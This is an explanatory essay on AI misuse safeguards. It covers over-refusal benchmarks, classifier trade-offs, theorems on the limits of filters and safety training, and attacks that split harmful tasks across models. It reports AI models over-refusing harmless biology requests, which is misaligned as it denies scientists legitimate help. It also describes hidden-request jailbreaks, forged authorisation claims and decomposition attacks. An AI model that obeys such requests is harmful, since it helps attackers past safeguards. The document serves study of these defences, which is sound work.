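In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts and retrained it, which reduced the number of biology queries passed to the weaker model by about 85%. People could now ask Fable 5 about their lab results or symptoms, and students could use it to learn biology. Most of the questions the original classifier diverted were evidently of little use to an attacker. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught the dangerous material, but published no figure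 for how much it missed.

The remaining restrictions are harder to narrow. Fable 5 continued to refuse requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design, which made it unusable for professional biology research and drug development. Anthropic could separate the easy cases by reading the requests, but for these it needed to know who was asking, so it planned to give access to researchers it had vetted.

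A blanket refusal is less suitable in cybersecurity, because programmers look for flaws in their own code every day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a compromise called a safety margin, in which the company sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless to make it less likely that a harmful one gets through. After researchers at Amazon found a way around the safeguards in June, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked their technique more than 99% of the time but also raised more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. Yet several less capable models that Anthropic tested could find the same flaws that Fable 5 had found for the Amazon researchers, so blocking this behaviour probably prevented little harm.

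An average can hide how unevenly this burden falls. Early data from Anthropic, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, showed that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions never switched to the weaker model. The users in the remaining sessions were concentrated in a few occupations, and presumably almost all of them were honest, since attackers are rare. At launch, a biologist would have met the block in almost every session, while someone who used the model only to write reports might never have noticed it.

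### Over-refusal in current models

A developer who wants a model to answer some requests in a field and refuse others has to rely on differences between the requests. The usual sign of failure is over-refusal, in which a model declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. For example, an early chatbot might have refused to explain how to "kill" a frozen computer program.

Models now rarely make mistakes of this simple kind. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) tested six models on 7,664 prompts, most of them harmless, from ten public test sets. The models did so well on the older over-refusal tests that they had little room to improve. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that its Claude Opus 5 had among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. Such results can depend on whether testers count only the model's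 own refusals or also the requests that a provider's classifier blocks. Jordan logged the two separately.

Harmful requests are much harder to tell from harmless ones in specialised science. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 47 protein-design tasks. Each task had three versions, worded almost identically, that differed only in the design target: a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen such as the one that causes tuberculosis, or either a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled pathogens. The table shows the share of requests that some of the models refused in May 2026.

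| Model | Human protein | Dangerous pathogen | Toxin or tightly controlled pathogen | Gap between last and first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 3.8 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100.0% | 23.4 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 29.8 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100.0% | 66.7 points |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 78.7 points |
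| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.4 points |

The gap in the last column has the same form as *D* − *F* in the formula above. Kimi K2.6 refused the most and Llama 3.3 70B the least, but both had a gap close to zero, so they barely distinguished between the requests. Models that refused more often were not reliably better at telling the requests apart. From Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7, refusals of the harmless requests more than doubled, while refusals in the riskiest group could not rise because they were already at 100%. Grok 4.20 had the largest gap of the 19 models, although six others refused more often.

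Grok's result shows that a usable signal exists in this field, but the signal concerns the proteins in a request rather than the intentions of the person making it. Weidener and colleagues wrote even the riskiest prompts in this part of the test as legitimate research, such as designing a molecule that binds to a toxin. A model that refuses all of them turns away scientists working on antidotes as well as people who intend harm. The gap therefore measures how well a model recognises a dangerous topic, and the model could be much worse at recognising a dangerous user.

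Occasionally a feature of the request is evidence about the person making it. Anthropic lets every user of Opus 5 search for security flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software, but blocks the same search in compiled programs, the form in which companies usually distribute it. People who defend a program typically have its source code, and people who search compiled programs are more often preparing an attack. The signal is imperfect because anyone, including attackers, can read the source code of open-source software.

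### Judging the answer instead of the user

A developer can also try to avoid the question of intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), by researchers at OpenAI, notes that a choice between answering and refusing suits dual-use requests badly, since a general answer may be harmless when a detailed one would be dangerous. The researchers instead trained models to judge the safety of their own output. These models answer safe questions fully, and for dual-use questions they give only the part that is safe to give anyone. The researchers report that this made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left safety on openly malicious requests about the same.

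Leaving out dangerous details answers Narayanan and Kapoor's objection in fields where the danger lies in specifics, such as the exact conditions for growing a pathogen. Who is asking doesn't matter if the answer would be safe in anyone's hands. But honest experts lose details they need for their work. The method also does nothing about phishing, because a phishing email has no dangerous detail to leave out.

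Current models are also not very good at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 115 sets of prompts. Each set presents the same task with a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious purpose, and includes four rewordings of the ambiguous prompt. Another AI model graded the answers for helpfulness and harm, and gave no credit for a helpful answer that was unsafe. The best model, GPT-5.4, scored 0.56 out of 1, and the average was 0.42. No model could be expected to score 1, though, because a malicious request often leaves little room for safe help.

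The models often gave an unsafe answer to at least one of the three versions of a task, and small changes in the wording of an ambiguous request could turn a safe answer into an unsafe one. Requests for an explanation or for help with a fault led to unsafe answers more often than requests for a step-by-step plan, perhaps because a plan looks more dangerous.

Uppaal and colleagues also found that answers discussing a risky topic in general terms were unsafe surprisingly often, because they could still reveal how something works or where its weak points are. Answers were much safer when the model replaced the request with a safer one and answered that in concrete terms. For example, a model asked how burglars defeat a type of lock might explain how to choose a better lock.

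A standard that requires a good model to help fully with any benign purpose has a weakness, because the model learns of the user's purpose only from the prompt. A malicious user who understands this will write a prompt that suggests a benign purpose.

### Agents and false context

The argument from missing context dates from when most people used models through a chat window. AI agents became common in 2025 and 2026, and an agent may have access to a user's files, accounts and long history of earlier work. An agent that writes a phishing email may also have built the fake login page the email links to. In that case the agent has seen the malicious content, and the argument's second premise fails.

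Narayanan and Kapoor had already accepted part of this point. They thought it far easier to judge whether an account with hundreds of queries had broken the rules than to judge a single query, though they were thinking of human analysts reviewing past records. Agents can apparently use some of the extra information as they work. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are two versions of one model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for them reports that Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer tasks about as often as other recent Claude models while still helping with harmless and dual-use security work.

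The user controls what an agent sees. A fraudster can ask it for the email and build the login page with another tool. He can also supply false context. Professional security testers break into computer systems with the owner's permission, and the same actions are a crime without it. The agent has only the user's word that permission was given, or a document that the user may have forged. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did, even though Mythos 5.1 is newer and much stronger at cybersecurity.

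An experiment by Weidener and colleagues suggests that a few words of context can greatly affect how often some models refuse requests. They gave five models the same 36 biology prompts with different system prompts, which are standing instructions written by whoever sets up the model. Depending on the system prompt, refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 percentage points for the two Anthropic models and by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the three models from other companies.

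This doesn't necessarily mean that the Anthropic models were better at recognising false context. Weidener and colleagues found that 99.8% of Anthropic's refusals in the main test cited the same general safety policy, which they took as a sign of a fixed filter rather than case-by-case judgement. A filter that ignores context is hard to deceive with false context, but it also can't take true context into account. One of the two models, Opus 4.7, refused three-quarters of the requests about harmless human proteins.

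Extra context therefore helps only as far as it is hard to fake. In the formula, it expands *t* from a single message to everything in the user's workspace, and honest and malicious workspaces probably differ more than single messages do. But an attacker can remove much of the difference by spending an afternoon inventing a research project. A verified identity or a record of years of ordinary work is much harder to invent, and the provider holds that information in its account records, outside the model's weights.

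## What do the impossibility theorems about filtering prove?

A provider that doubts a model's judgement can add a filter, such as a classifier, to check prompts before they reach the model or answers before they reach the user. Since 2023, several groups have published theorems about the limits of filters and safety training, and Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) brought one result to a wide audience. How much each theorem matters in practice depends on its assumptions, which vary considerably.

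### Judging what a program will do

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) treats filtering as sorting strings of text. Let *P* be the set of strings the provider permits. The filter passes a string in *P* unchanged and replaces any other with one in *P*, such as a refusal. A syntactic filter judges form, such as whether a text contains banned words. A semantic filter judges meaning, such as whether a text explains how to commit a crime. Almost every safeguard against misuse has to be semantic, and the paper argues that semantic filters face two mathematical limits.

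A provider may want to block code that would act as malware, which requires predicting what a program will do. Rice's theorem, from 1953, rules out a perfect method. If some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. In the formal version, programs are Turing machines, idealised computers with unlimited memory, and *L*(*M*) is the set of inputs that machine *M* accepts. If a collection contains some but not all of the sets that Turing machines can accept, no algorithm can decide for every *M* whether *L*(*M*) belongs to the collection.

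Suppose a perfect checker could determine whether any given program will ever delete a user's files. For any harmless calculation *Q*, we could write a program that runs *Q* and then deletes the files. This program deletes the files only if *Q* finishes, so the checker could determine whether any *Q* ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

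Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, but they argue that the problem is hard in practice too, citing the long struggle to detect viruses. More importantly, the theorem doesn't show that filters must let malware through. It rules out only a checker that is right about every program. A cautious filter could approve only programs it can prove harmless and refuse the rest. This would stop all malware of the kind it checks for, but also reject a great deal of harmless code. The theorem also doesn't apply to text that isn't a program, such as a phishing email.

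### A code the filter doesn't know

The other limit applies to ordinary text of limited length. Suppose a user has a reversible code *g*, such as a cipher, and the model can answer in that code when asked. A recipe for a nerve agent is just as dangerous in cipher if the reader can decode it. Glukhov and colleagues therefore require a semantic filter to be consistent, meaning that if it forbids a string *x*, it must also forbid *g*(*x*) for any user who can reverse *g*.

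Now suppose that the filter reads only the answer and that the user may hold any reversible code. The theorem is that *P*, the set of permitted strings, must then be either ∅ or Σⁿ, the set of all strings up to length *n*. The provider therefore has to forbid everything or permit everything.

An example with four strings is enough to show the proof. Suppose the possible answers are 00, 01, 10 and 11, and the provider forbids only 11.

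| Code the user may hold | Answer that reaches the filter | What the user reads after decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Swap 00 and 11 | 00 | 11 |
| Swap 01 and 11 | 01 | 11 |
| Swap 10 and 11 | 10 | 11 |

Each permitted answer could be an encoded version of the forbidden one, so the consistency rule requires the provider to forbid all three. The provider can avoid this only by forbidding nothing. The same argument works for any number of strings, because for every permitted string and every forbidden one there is a code that swaps them.

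The proof is valid, but it requires the filter to forbid any answer that may be harmful. Only a provider that has promised to let nothing harmful through has to meet that requirement. A provider that promises a low probability of harm can consider how likely a given answer is to be a coded recipe, and for most answers the probability is tiny.

Most of the codes in the proof would also be useless to an attacker. To write a code that swaps a particular poem with a recipe, someone must already have the recipe. In *Position*, a later version of the work, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) accept that attackers usually don't know the model's possible answers in advance and would need a general-purpose cipher. A filter can refuse the obvious gibberish that a simple cipher produces, though this would annoy programmers who work with encoded data. Methods that hide a message inside natural-looking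 text are harder to filter.

The theorem also assumes that the model can apply any encoding the user describes. Language models often made mistakes at this in 2023, but Glukhov and colleagues expected the assumption to become more realistic as models gained tools for running code. Many models now have such tools, so the theorem has become more relevant in this respect.

Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem doesn't apply to a filter that reads the prompt as well as the answer, since the user has to tell the model which encoding to use. But the filter must then understand the instructions. If the prompt describes the encoding as a program, the filter may have to run that program to find out what it does, and it could end up doing as much computation as the model.

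A provider can also return to a syntactic rule and permit only answers from an approved list. It can then check every answer in advance, but the model becomes little more than a lookup table. A user can still combine several permitted answers into something harmful, which is a separate problem.

### Time-lock puzzles

Filters usually have much less computing power than the models they protect, because a large filter would be slow and expensive. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) use time-lock puzzles to prove a theorem based on this difference.

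A time-lock puzzle is a locked message that anyone can open after doing a set amount of work. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed the standard version in 1996. The sender multiplies two large prime numbers, *p* and *q*, to get *n*, and picks a number *r* smaller than *n*. The solution to the puzzle is

*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*,

which means squaring *r* again and again, *t* times in all, and keeping only the remainder after division by *n*. Each squaring needs the result of the previous one, so using more computers at once doesn't help. The sender has a shortcut. Knowing *p* and *q*, she can work out *e* = 2^*t* mod (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1) and then compute *r*^*e* mod *n*, which gives the same solution in far fewer steps.

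For example, let *p* = 7, *q* = 11, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10, so that *n* = 77. Someone who doesn't know the primes has to start with *r* and square ten times, getting 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The sender divides 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by 60 and gets a remainder of 4, so she needs only 2⁴ = 16. With numbers this small, anyone can find the primes or notice that the results repeat. In a real puzzle, *n* has hundreds of digits, and the sender can make *t* as large as she likes.

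The theorem assumes that there is no faster way to open such a puzzle, which nobody has proved. A large quantum computer could break the 1996 version by finding *p* and *q*. Ball and colleagues point to newer puzzles, based on a different mathematical problem, that may be secure against quantum computers.

### Filters much faster than the model

The proof relies on there being a great many ways to phrase innocent prompts. Ball and colleagues represent honest users by a program *G* that writes innocent prompts by making random choices. An attacker's program *G*′ locks a harmful request in a time-lock puzzle, disguises the result as random numbers, and uses those numbers to make the choices that *G* would have made at random. The resulting prompt reads like any other innocent prompt. A specially built model *M*′ can recover the numbers from the prompt, solve the puzzle and answer the hidden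 request.

Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Lecture 18*, give a precise statement in their notes on an MIT lecture by Gluch, one of the theorem's authors. Let *M* be any model that takes about *t* steps to produce each token, a word or part of a word. If the innocent prompts are varied enough, harmful requests are rare among possible requests, and time-lock puzzles are secure, then there exist a *G*′ and an *M*′ such that:

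1. When *M*′ receives a prompt that hides a harmful request *m*, it responds almost exactly as *M* would respond to *m*.
2. When *M*′ receives an innocent prompt from *G*, it almost always responds exactly as *M* would.
3. No filter that takes far fewer than *t*^ε steps can tell the two kinds of prompt apart much better than by guessing, where ε is a constant between 0 and 1.

The third condition means that *D* − *F*, the gap between detection and false alarms, is close to zero for every such filter. The prompts differ, unlike the identical texts in the phishing example, and *M*′ detects the difference, but a fast filter doesn't have time to find it.

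Which filters the theorem covers depends on the exponent ε. If ε were ½ and the model took a trillion steps, the theorem would apply to filters that take far fewer than a million. A filter with 1% of the model's steps would take 10 billion, so the theorem as stated wouldn't cover it. Stronger assumptions about the puzzles might close some of this gap, since the fastest known way of opening them takes time proportional to *t*. But the published version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), goes further than the theorem when it concludes that "resources invested in safety must match or exceed those invested in capability".

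Ball and colleagues also consider filters that rewrite a suspicious prompt before passing it on. They prove that a harmful request hidden in the prompt can survive any kind of editing that a watermark, a hidden signal that identifies text as machine-written, can survive. Researchers have designed watermarks to survive certain kinds of editing.

### Which models does this apply to?

Ball and colleagues construct *M*′ for the proof, with a procedure for finding and obeying hidden requests, and no one has deployed it. The theorem rules out a filter that works for every possible model, including one built to defeat the filter. Marinov and Fitzgerald stress that it doesn't show that an arbitrary deployed model is open to attack. Quanta Magazine concluded much more broadly that there will always be a way through any filter, but the theorem doesn't support this for a particular model that its developer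 trained honestly.

The result is most useful to someone who must make a model safe without being able to inspect it. A regulator who requires a filter on a company's model but has no access to the weights can't rule out that the model resembles *M*′, whether by design or because someone tampered with its training. Ball and colleagues therefore recommend that government auditors have access to models' internals. A company filtering its own model against outside criminals is in a better position, because the model hasn't been set up to help them.

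Ball and colleagues accept that *M*′ looks contrived but argue that real models do similar things. In October 2025, a team led by Jaiden Fairoze published an attack, inspired by Ball and colleagues' work, that got forbidden answers from several commercial chatbots. This is evidence that real models sometimes decode a hidden request without being built to. It is weaker evidence about filters, because accounts differ on what the attack defeated. Quanta Magazine describes it as getting past filters, while Ball and colleagues describe the safeguards as built into the models themselves. If Ball and colleagues are right, the attack is at least as much evidence against refusal training as against filters.

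The input-filter theorem also doesn't rule out adding a second filter on the model's answers. *M*′ gives its harmful answer in plain text, so this second filter could catch what the prompt filter missed. Ball and colleagues need a separate theorem to rule out this remedy.

### Harm that the answer doesn't reveal

The output-filter theorem uses a measure of harm, *H*, which assigns 0 to a harmless answer and higher numbers to more harmful ones. Neither the model nor the filter has access to *H* while in use, though both may have been trained on examples. Ball and colleagues think of *H* as the harm an answer turns out to cause in the world once someone has acted on it.

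The theorems on output filtering prove that every model *M* has a counterpart *M*′ whose harmful answers no efficient filter can tell from *M*'s harmless ones, given some measure of harm *H*′. A filter is efficient if its running time doesn't grow explosively with the size of the task. The result holds even if the filter reads both prompt and answer and has more computing power than the model. The proof again hides a message in a time-lock puzzle, this time inside the answer.

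The theorem allows for a stronger filter but is less realistic, because Ball and colleagues choose the measure of harm as well as the model. Solving their puzzle takes exponentially longer than running *M*, which is too long for a criminal as well as for the filter. A more practical worry is that a criminal may have a week to decode an answer while the filter has a second. Ball and colleagues concluded in 2026 that output filters can't prevent harm if they have less computing power than the people who use the output.

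They also say that output filtering is trivial when harm is easy to recognise, so the theorem does not rule out checking a plain-text answer for the genetic sequence of smallpox. It matters more when a filter may have no reliable way to judge an answer's consequences in advance. Their example is a long business plan that would quietly exclude certain groups of customers.

### Behaviour that training makes rare

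Relying on training instead of filters also has a limit. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves a theorem, cited by Tegmark and Omohundro, that if training makes a bad behaviour rare without removing it, some prompt will bring it back.

Wolf and colleagues treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part:

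*P* = α*P*₋ + (1 − α)*P*₊

*P* gives the probability of each text the model might produce, *P*₋ and *P*₊ give the corresponding probabilities for the bad and good parts, and α is the weight of the bad part before the model receives a prompt. Good training makes α very small, but the weights change with the prompt. The bad part gains weight if it would be far more likely than the good part to produce the text of the prompt.

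Suppose each sentence of such a prompt multiplies the odds in favour of the bad part by *e*^β. After *n* sentences the odds are

α/(1 − α) × *e*^(β*n*),

so the two parts have about equal weight when *n* = ln(1/α)/β. The full theorem adds a few terms to this length in order to guarantee behaviour almost as bad as that of *P*₋ itself.

Because of the logarithm, making a behaviour much rarer only slightly lengthens the prompt an attacker needs. From experiments on Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimate that ln(1/α) lies between 18 and 30, and β between 5 and 20. If β is 5 and α is about 1 in 66 million, the parts reach equal weight after 3.6 sentences. Reducing α to about 1 in 10 trillion, which makes the behaviour some 160,000 times rarer, raises this only to 6 sentences.

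Other common precautions also lengthen the prompt an attacker needs without making the attack impossible. Standing instructions to behave well increase the required length in proportion to their own length. Generating *k* answers and choosing the best adds only a term in ln *k*. In a conversation, the model's own refusals become part of the text and strengthen the good part, so the attacker has to write more.

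Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, which lost its good behaviour after about three sentences. But they tested agreeableness and opposition to immigration, which are attitudes rather than dangerous skills. A prompt that brings out a malicious personality can't supply knowledge the model never had. They also couldn't extract the model's real "bad part", so they trained a separate copy to behave badly and used it as a stand-in.

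The slogan that any possible behaviour can be brought out omits some of the theorem's assumptions. Language models give almost every string some tiny probability, but the theorem also requires a bad part that stays bad whatever the prompt and remains distinguishable from the good part as the text gets longer. If the difference fades, the attacker may need a much longer prompt. A limit on prompt length can then be a real safeguard, though it would make models less useful now that people use them to read whole books and large programs.

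Wolf and colleagues also found that β was about five times larger in the model with safety training than in the same model without it. They conjecture that such training makes bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct, and so easier to bring out on purpose.

Later work has extended the argument to models with filters. In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) consider training that changes the probabilities of a model's answers without making any possible answer impossible. They argue that a filter with limited computing power may not remove all the harm that remains after such training. When they tested several current models with filters allowed more and more queries, harmful answers became less common, then levelled off above zero, at what they call a harm floor.

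This experiment is weak evidence for a permanent floor. Several of the filters and the measure of harm scored answers largely by keywords, and more queries won't help a filter that misses a harmful answer. A filter that detected every harmful answer and could refuse would have no floor. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the theory of language models, lists as an open question whether anyone can guarantee mathematically that a model will not behave harmfully.

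### The assumptions compared

| Theorem | Worst case or typical case? | Some model or every model? | What does the filter receive? | How strong may the filter be? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice's theorem, as Glukhov and colleagues apply it | Worst case: every checker is wrong about some program | Every model that handles arbitrary programs | The program | Any strength |
| Unknown code (Glukhov and colleagues) | Worst case: the user might hold any code | Every model that can apply any code | The answer only | Any strength |
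| Input filter (Ball and colleagues) | Typical prompts from the attacker, but a worst-case model | Some model, built for the proof | The prompt only | Much faster than the model |
| Output filter (Ball and colleagues) | Worst-case model and worst-case measure of harm | Some model, built for the proof | The prompt and the answer | Any efficient program, even one stronger than the model |
| Rare behaviour (Wolf and colleagues) | Worst-case prompt, though most long prompts from the bad part work | Every model with a distinct, lasting bad part | No filter is involved | No filter is involved |

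None of the theorems covers the ordinary case, in which a typical attacker faces a model that its developer trained honestly and a filter that reads the whole exchange. Experiments have to establish how well safeguards work in that case. The theorems rule out some absolute promises and show what stronger ones would require of a provider.

### A filter as strong as the model

The input-filter theorem does not rule out a filter about as powerful as the model. Such a filter would roughly double the computation if it examined every exchange as thoroughly as the model does. Ball and colleagues also think it would defeat the purpose. If people trust the filter, they could use it instead of the model. If they don't, they still have to make it safe, which is the problem they started with. Ball and colleagues conclude that an AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgement.

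Ball and colleagues use this to criticise a 2025 proposal by Yoshua Bengio and others for a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world without pursuing goals and could act as a guardrail for more active systems. Bengio and his co-authors agree that the guardrail would have to be as intelligent as the system it oversees. Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would then use the untrusted system.

One reasonable answer is that a company may want one model for its skill at programming and another for its caution, and an attacker may find it harder to fool both at once than to fool either. Another is that the theorem doesn't show that an equally strong filter would fail, as Marinov and Fitzgerald say explicitly, though such a filter might have weaknesses of its own. The conclusion about intelligence and judgement is therefore partly a philosophical interpretation, and it no longer appears in the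 title or abstract of the published version.

Another way around these results is to monitor the model's internal activity. If a model decodes a hidden request, the decoded meaning may appear in that activity, where a monitor could detect it without having to decode the request itself. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) recommends this approach, partly because an external filter needs a separate run of a second model and has no access to the first model's internal states. The provider needs access to those states and a monitor fitted to each model, and still gets no guarantee. Glukhov and colleagues left such methods out of their analysis because internal signals are at best a proxy for whether a text is harmful, and attackers may learn to mislead the monitor.

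Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, look for positive theorems instead. They define one condition for helpful answers and another for harmless ones, and prove that designers can work on the two separately and combine the results soundly. This is compatible with the work of Ball and colleagues, whose concern is that a filter may be unable to tell whether a given answer meets a definition of harmlessness. Villa and colleagues assume that such a definition is already available, though they accept that people disagree about what it should be.

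### Missing context and missing computing power

Ball and colleagues' result is a reason not to rely on filters outside the model, because a fast filter may lack the computing power to work out what a prompt asks for. This is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's argument from context, which is a reason not to rely on the model itself. Even a model that interprets a prompt perfectly may have no information about the user.

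Moving the safeguard therefore solves only one of the two problems. A filter as powerful as the model would be no better at recognising the phishing email. Full access to a customer's records wouldn't let a small filter solve a time-lock puzzle, although it might give the provider other grounds for suspicion. To protect against both, a provider needs account information to judge the person making the request and something as capable as the model to interpret it.

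Glukhov and colleagues conclude from their theorems that developers should treat misuse as a computer security problem. Security engineers have long worked with problems they can't solve completely. They don't expect a virus scanner to recognise every virus, so they also limit what each user and program may do, and watch for signs that something has gone wrong.

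## Can harmless answers add up to a harmful result?

The theorems on filters concern whether a filter can recognise a harmful prompt or answer. Even if a filter stopped every harmful answer, some users could still cause harm by combining harmless ones.

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes a real case in which fraudsters applied for remote jobs under false identities and used language models at each stage of recruitment. They asked the models for cover letters and answers to interview questions, as honest applicants do, and no single request revealed the fraud.

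In what researchers call decomposition, a user splits a harmful task into parts that each look harmless. Unlike in a jailbreak, every answer follows the model's rules, so even a model that applied them perfectly would give the same answers.

### Permitted parts and a forbidden whole

Glukhov and colleagues made the general argument in 2023, in the same paper that applied Rice's theorem to filters. They write a forbidden text as *w* = *S*(*e*₁, …, *e*ₙ), where the *e*'s are permitted pieces and *S* is the structure that joins them. A user can request each piece in a separate conversation, and a filter on one conversation doesn't receive the other pieces or the structure. Isaac Asimov had noticed a similar loophole in his fictional laws of robotics, which would let several robots together poison someone by each performing an innocent step.

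The argument applies even to a filter that permits only answers from an approved list. If the list had only two answers, a user could still treat one as 0 and the other as 1, and have the model spell out a forbidden text one binary digit at a time. A filter on prompts might catch the instructions for doing this, but a filter on answers could prevent it only by permitting a single answer.

Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the user has to know which pieces to ask for and how they fit together. A model that prints the alphabet has supplied every letter in a recipe, but it has not helped anyone write the recipe, because putting the letters in order requires already knowing it. Decomposition is therefore a threat only when the pieces give the attacker something they lack and the attacker can do the rest. Whether both conditions hold depends on the task, and only experiments can determine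 it.

### A capable model and a compliant one

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) describes an attacker who uses two models. One is a leading model that is capable but refuses harmful requests, and the other is a weaker open-weight model that often complies but makes more mistakes. The attacker can send the hard, harmless parts of a task to the leading model and the easy, harmful parts to the weaker one.

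In their formal set-up, the attacker has a set of models 𝓜 and a test *r*, where *r*(*o*) = 1 if *o* is the harmful output the attacker wants and 0 otherwise. At turn *n* the attacker reviews all earlier prompts and answers, chooses a model *m*ₙ from 𝓜 and a prompt *x*ₙ, and receives the output *o*ₙ = *m*ₙ(*x*ₙ). The attacker wins if *r*(*o*ₙ) = 1 at any turn before a fixed limit. When 𝓜 contains only one model, this is ordinary misuse, the only case a single-model safety test covers.

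Their main experiment tested whether models could write programs with a deliberate security flaw, which an attacker might slip into a public software project and exploit later. Claude 3 Opus wrote 100 programming problems and three flaws for each, making 300 examples. In the combined attack, a Claude 3 model wrote a sound program without being told about the flaw, and a weak model then added it. For comparison, each model tried the whole task alone, first in one request and then in steps. GPT-4 judged whether each program both worked and contained the flaw. The table shows the success rates.

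| Weak model | Alone, in one request | Alone, in steps | Combined with Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 17.0% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 16.3% | 31.3% |

Claude 3 Opus never succeeded alone because it nearly always refused, and Llama 2 70B alone succeeded at most 3.3% of the time, but together they reached 43%. The gain came from combining the models, since splitting the task into steps without a second model helped little or made things worse. Other pairs gained less than this one. Mistral 7B already succeeded about a quarter of the time alone, and pairing it with Opus doubled that rate. Mixtral's rate rose only from 25% to 31%, and when Jones and colleagues paired Mixtral with the smallest Claude 3 model, it did no better than it had alone.

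For tasks that are hard for a person to split, Jones and colleagues had the weak model generate related but harmless problems, sent them to the leading model, and gave the solutions to the weak model as examples. This also raised success rates for hacking scripts and manipulative tweets.

The evidence has weaknesses. One AI model wrote the problems and another judged the results, because paying experts to check all 12,000 programs would have cost too much. Jones and colleagues reply that a judge's mistakes are unlikely to explain a jump from 3% to 43%. This is reasonable, but the argument doesn't apply to a difference as small as Mixtral's. The misuse is also fairly mild, since a competent programmer could add a flaw by hand. Jones and colleagues answer that combining models matters when an attacker wants to automate the work, or when the harmless part is too hard for any human.

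### Results with later models

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues thought most existing tests were unsuitable for measuring decomposition, because either weak models could do the tasks alone or strong models didn't refuse them. They generated 4,800 candidate questions and kept a question only if weak models usually got it wrong, safety-trained models refused it, and several capable models that rarely refused gave the same answer. Only 50 biology questions remained. A weak model then broke each question into harmless parts, put these to a strong model and combined the answers.

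When asked directly, GPT-5 gave the correct answer to 1.3% of the questions. The best of four jailbreaks raised this to 18.7%, and decomposition raised it to 45–51%. Decomposition made much less difference to o3-mini, which answered 78% of the questions when asked directly, and several jailbreaks worked slightly better than decomposition on that model. Decomposition therefore helped most against the models that refused most. GPT-5's safeguards still had some effect, since it answered only 48% of the parts into which the questions were split.

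These percentages overstate what an attacker would gain in practice. The questions are multiple-choice, so guessing earns some marks, and the answers counted as correct are the ones that AI models agreed on. Making a weapon also takes much more than answering exam questions.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested AI agents on 253 harmful tasks in ordinary workplace software, such as falsifying an audit record or altering an invoice. Another model split each task into three to nine parts. Leading agents often refused the whole tasks but rarely refused the parts, which they usually completed because they were easier. Three classifiers each labelled about 97% of the parts harmless. The results show that many kinds of office crime can be split this way, but not what share of all harmful tasks can be, because the researchers designed these tasks to be easy to split.

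### Harm as information gained

Privacy researchers faced a similar problem years earlier. Removing names from a database failed to protect the people in it, because a combination of ordinary facts could still identify someone. Researchers responded by limiting how much all the released answers together could reveal about one person. In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) apply the same idea to misuse. They measure how much an attacker learned, rather than whether a model printed something forbidden.

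Suppose an attacker wants the answer to a forbidden question. Let *p* be the probability that the attacker gives to the correct answer before using the model, and *p*′ the probability afterwards. The leakage is

*p*′ log₂(*p*′/*p*),

measured in bits. If there are four possible answers and the attacker has no idea which is right, then *p* is 25%. Raising it to 50% leaks 0.5 bits, raising it to 90% leaks about 1.7 bits, and certainty takes 2 bits. The *p*′ at the front reduces the weight of changes that leave the attacker almost as ignorant as before. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% counts for a hundredth as much as a rise from 10% to 90%, although both multiply the attacker's confidence by nine.

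To give a guarantee, the provider must keep the expected leakage below a set limit for every attacker it considers and every set of *k* questions. Checking every possible set is hopeless, so Glukhov and colleagues start from a limit on single answers. If each answer leaks at most ε, then *k* answers together leak at most

*k*ε + a term for the dependence between answers.

The second term is needed because answers can reveal more together than separately. Suppose the code to a safe is the last two digits of the sum of two random numbers. Either number alone reveals nothing about the code, but the two together reveal it completely. The term is zero if the answers are independent of each other once the secret is fixed.

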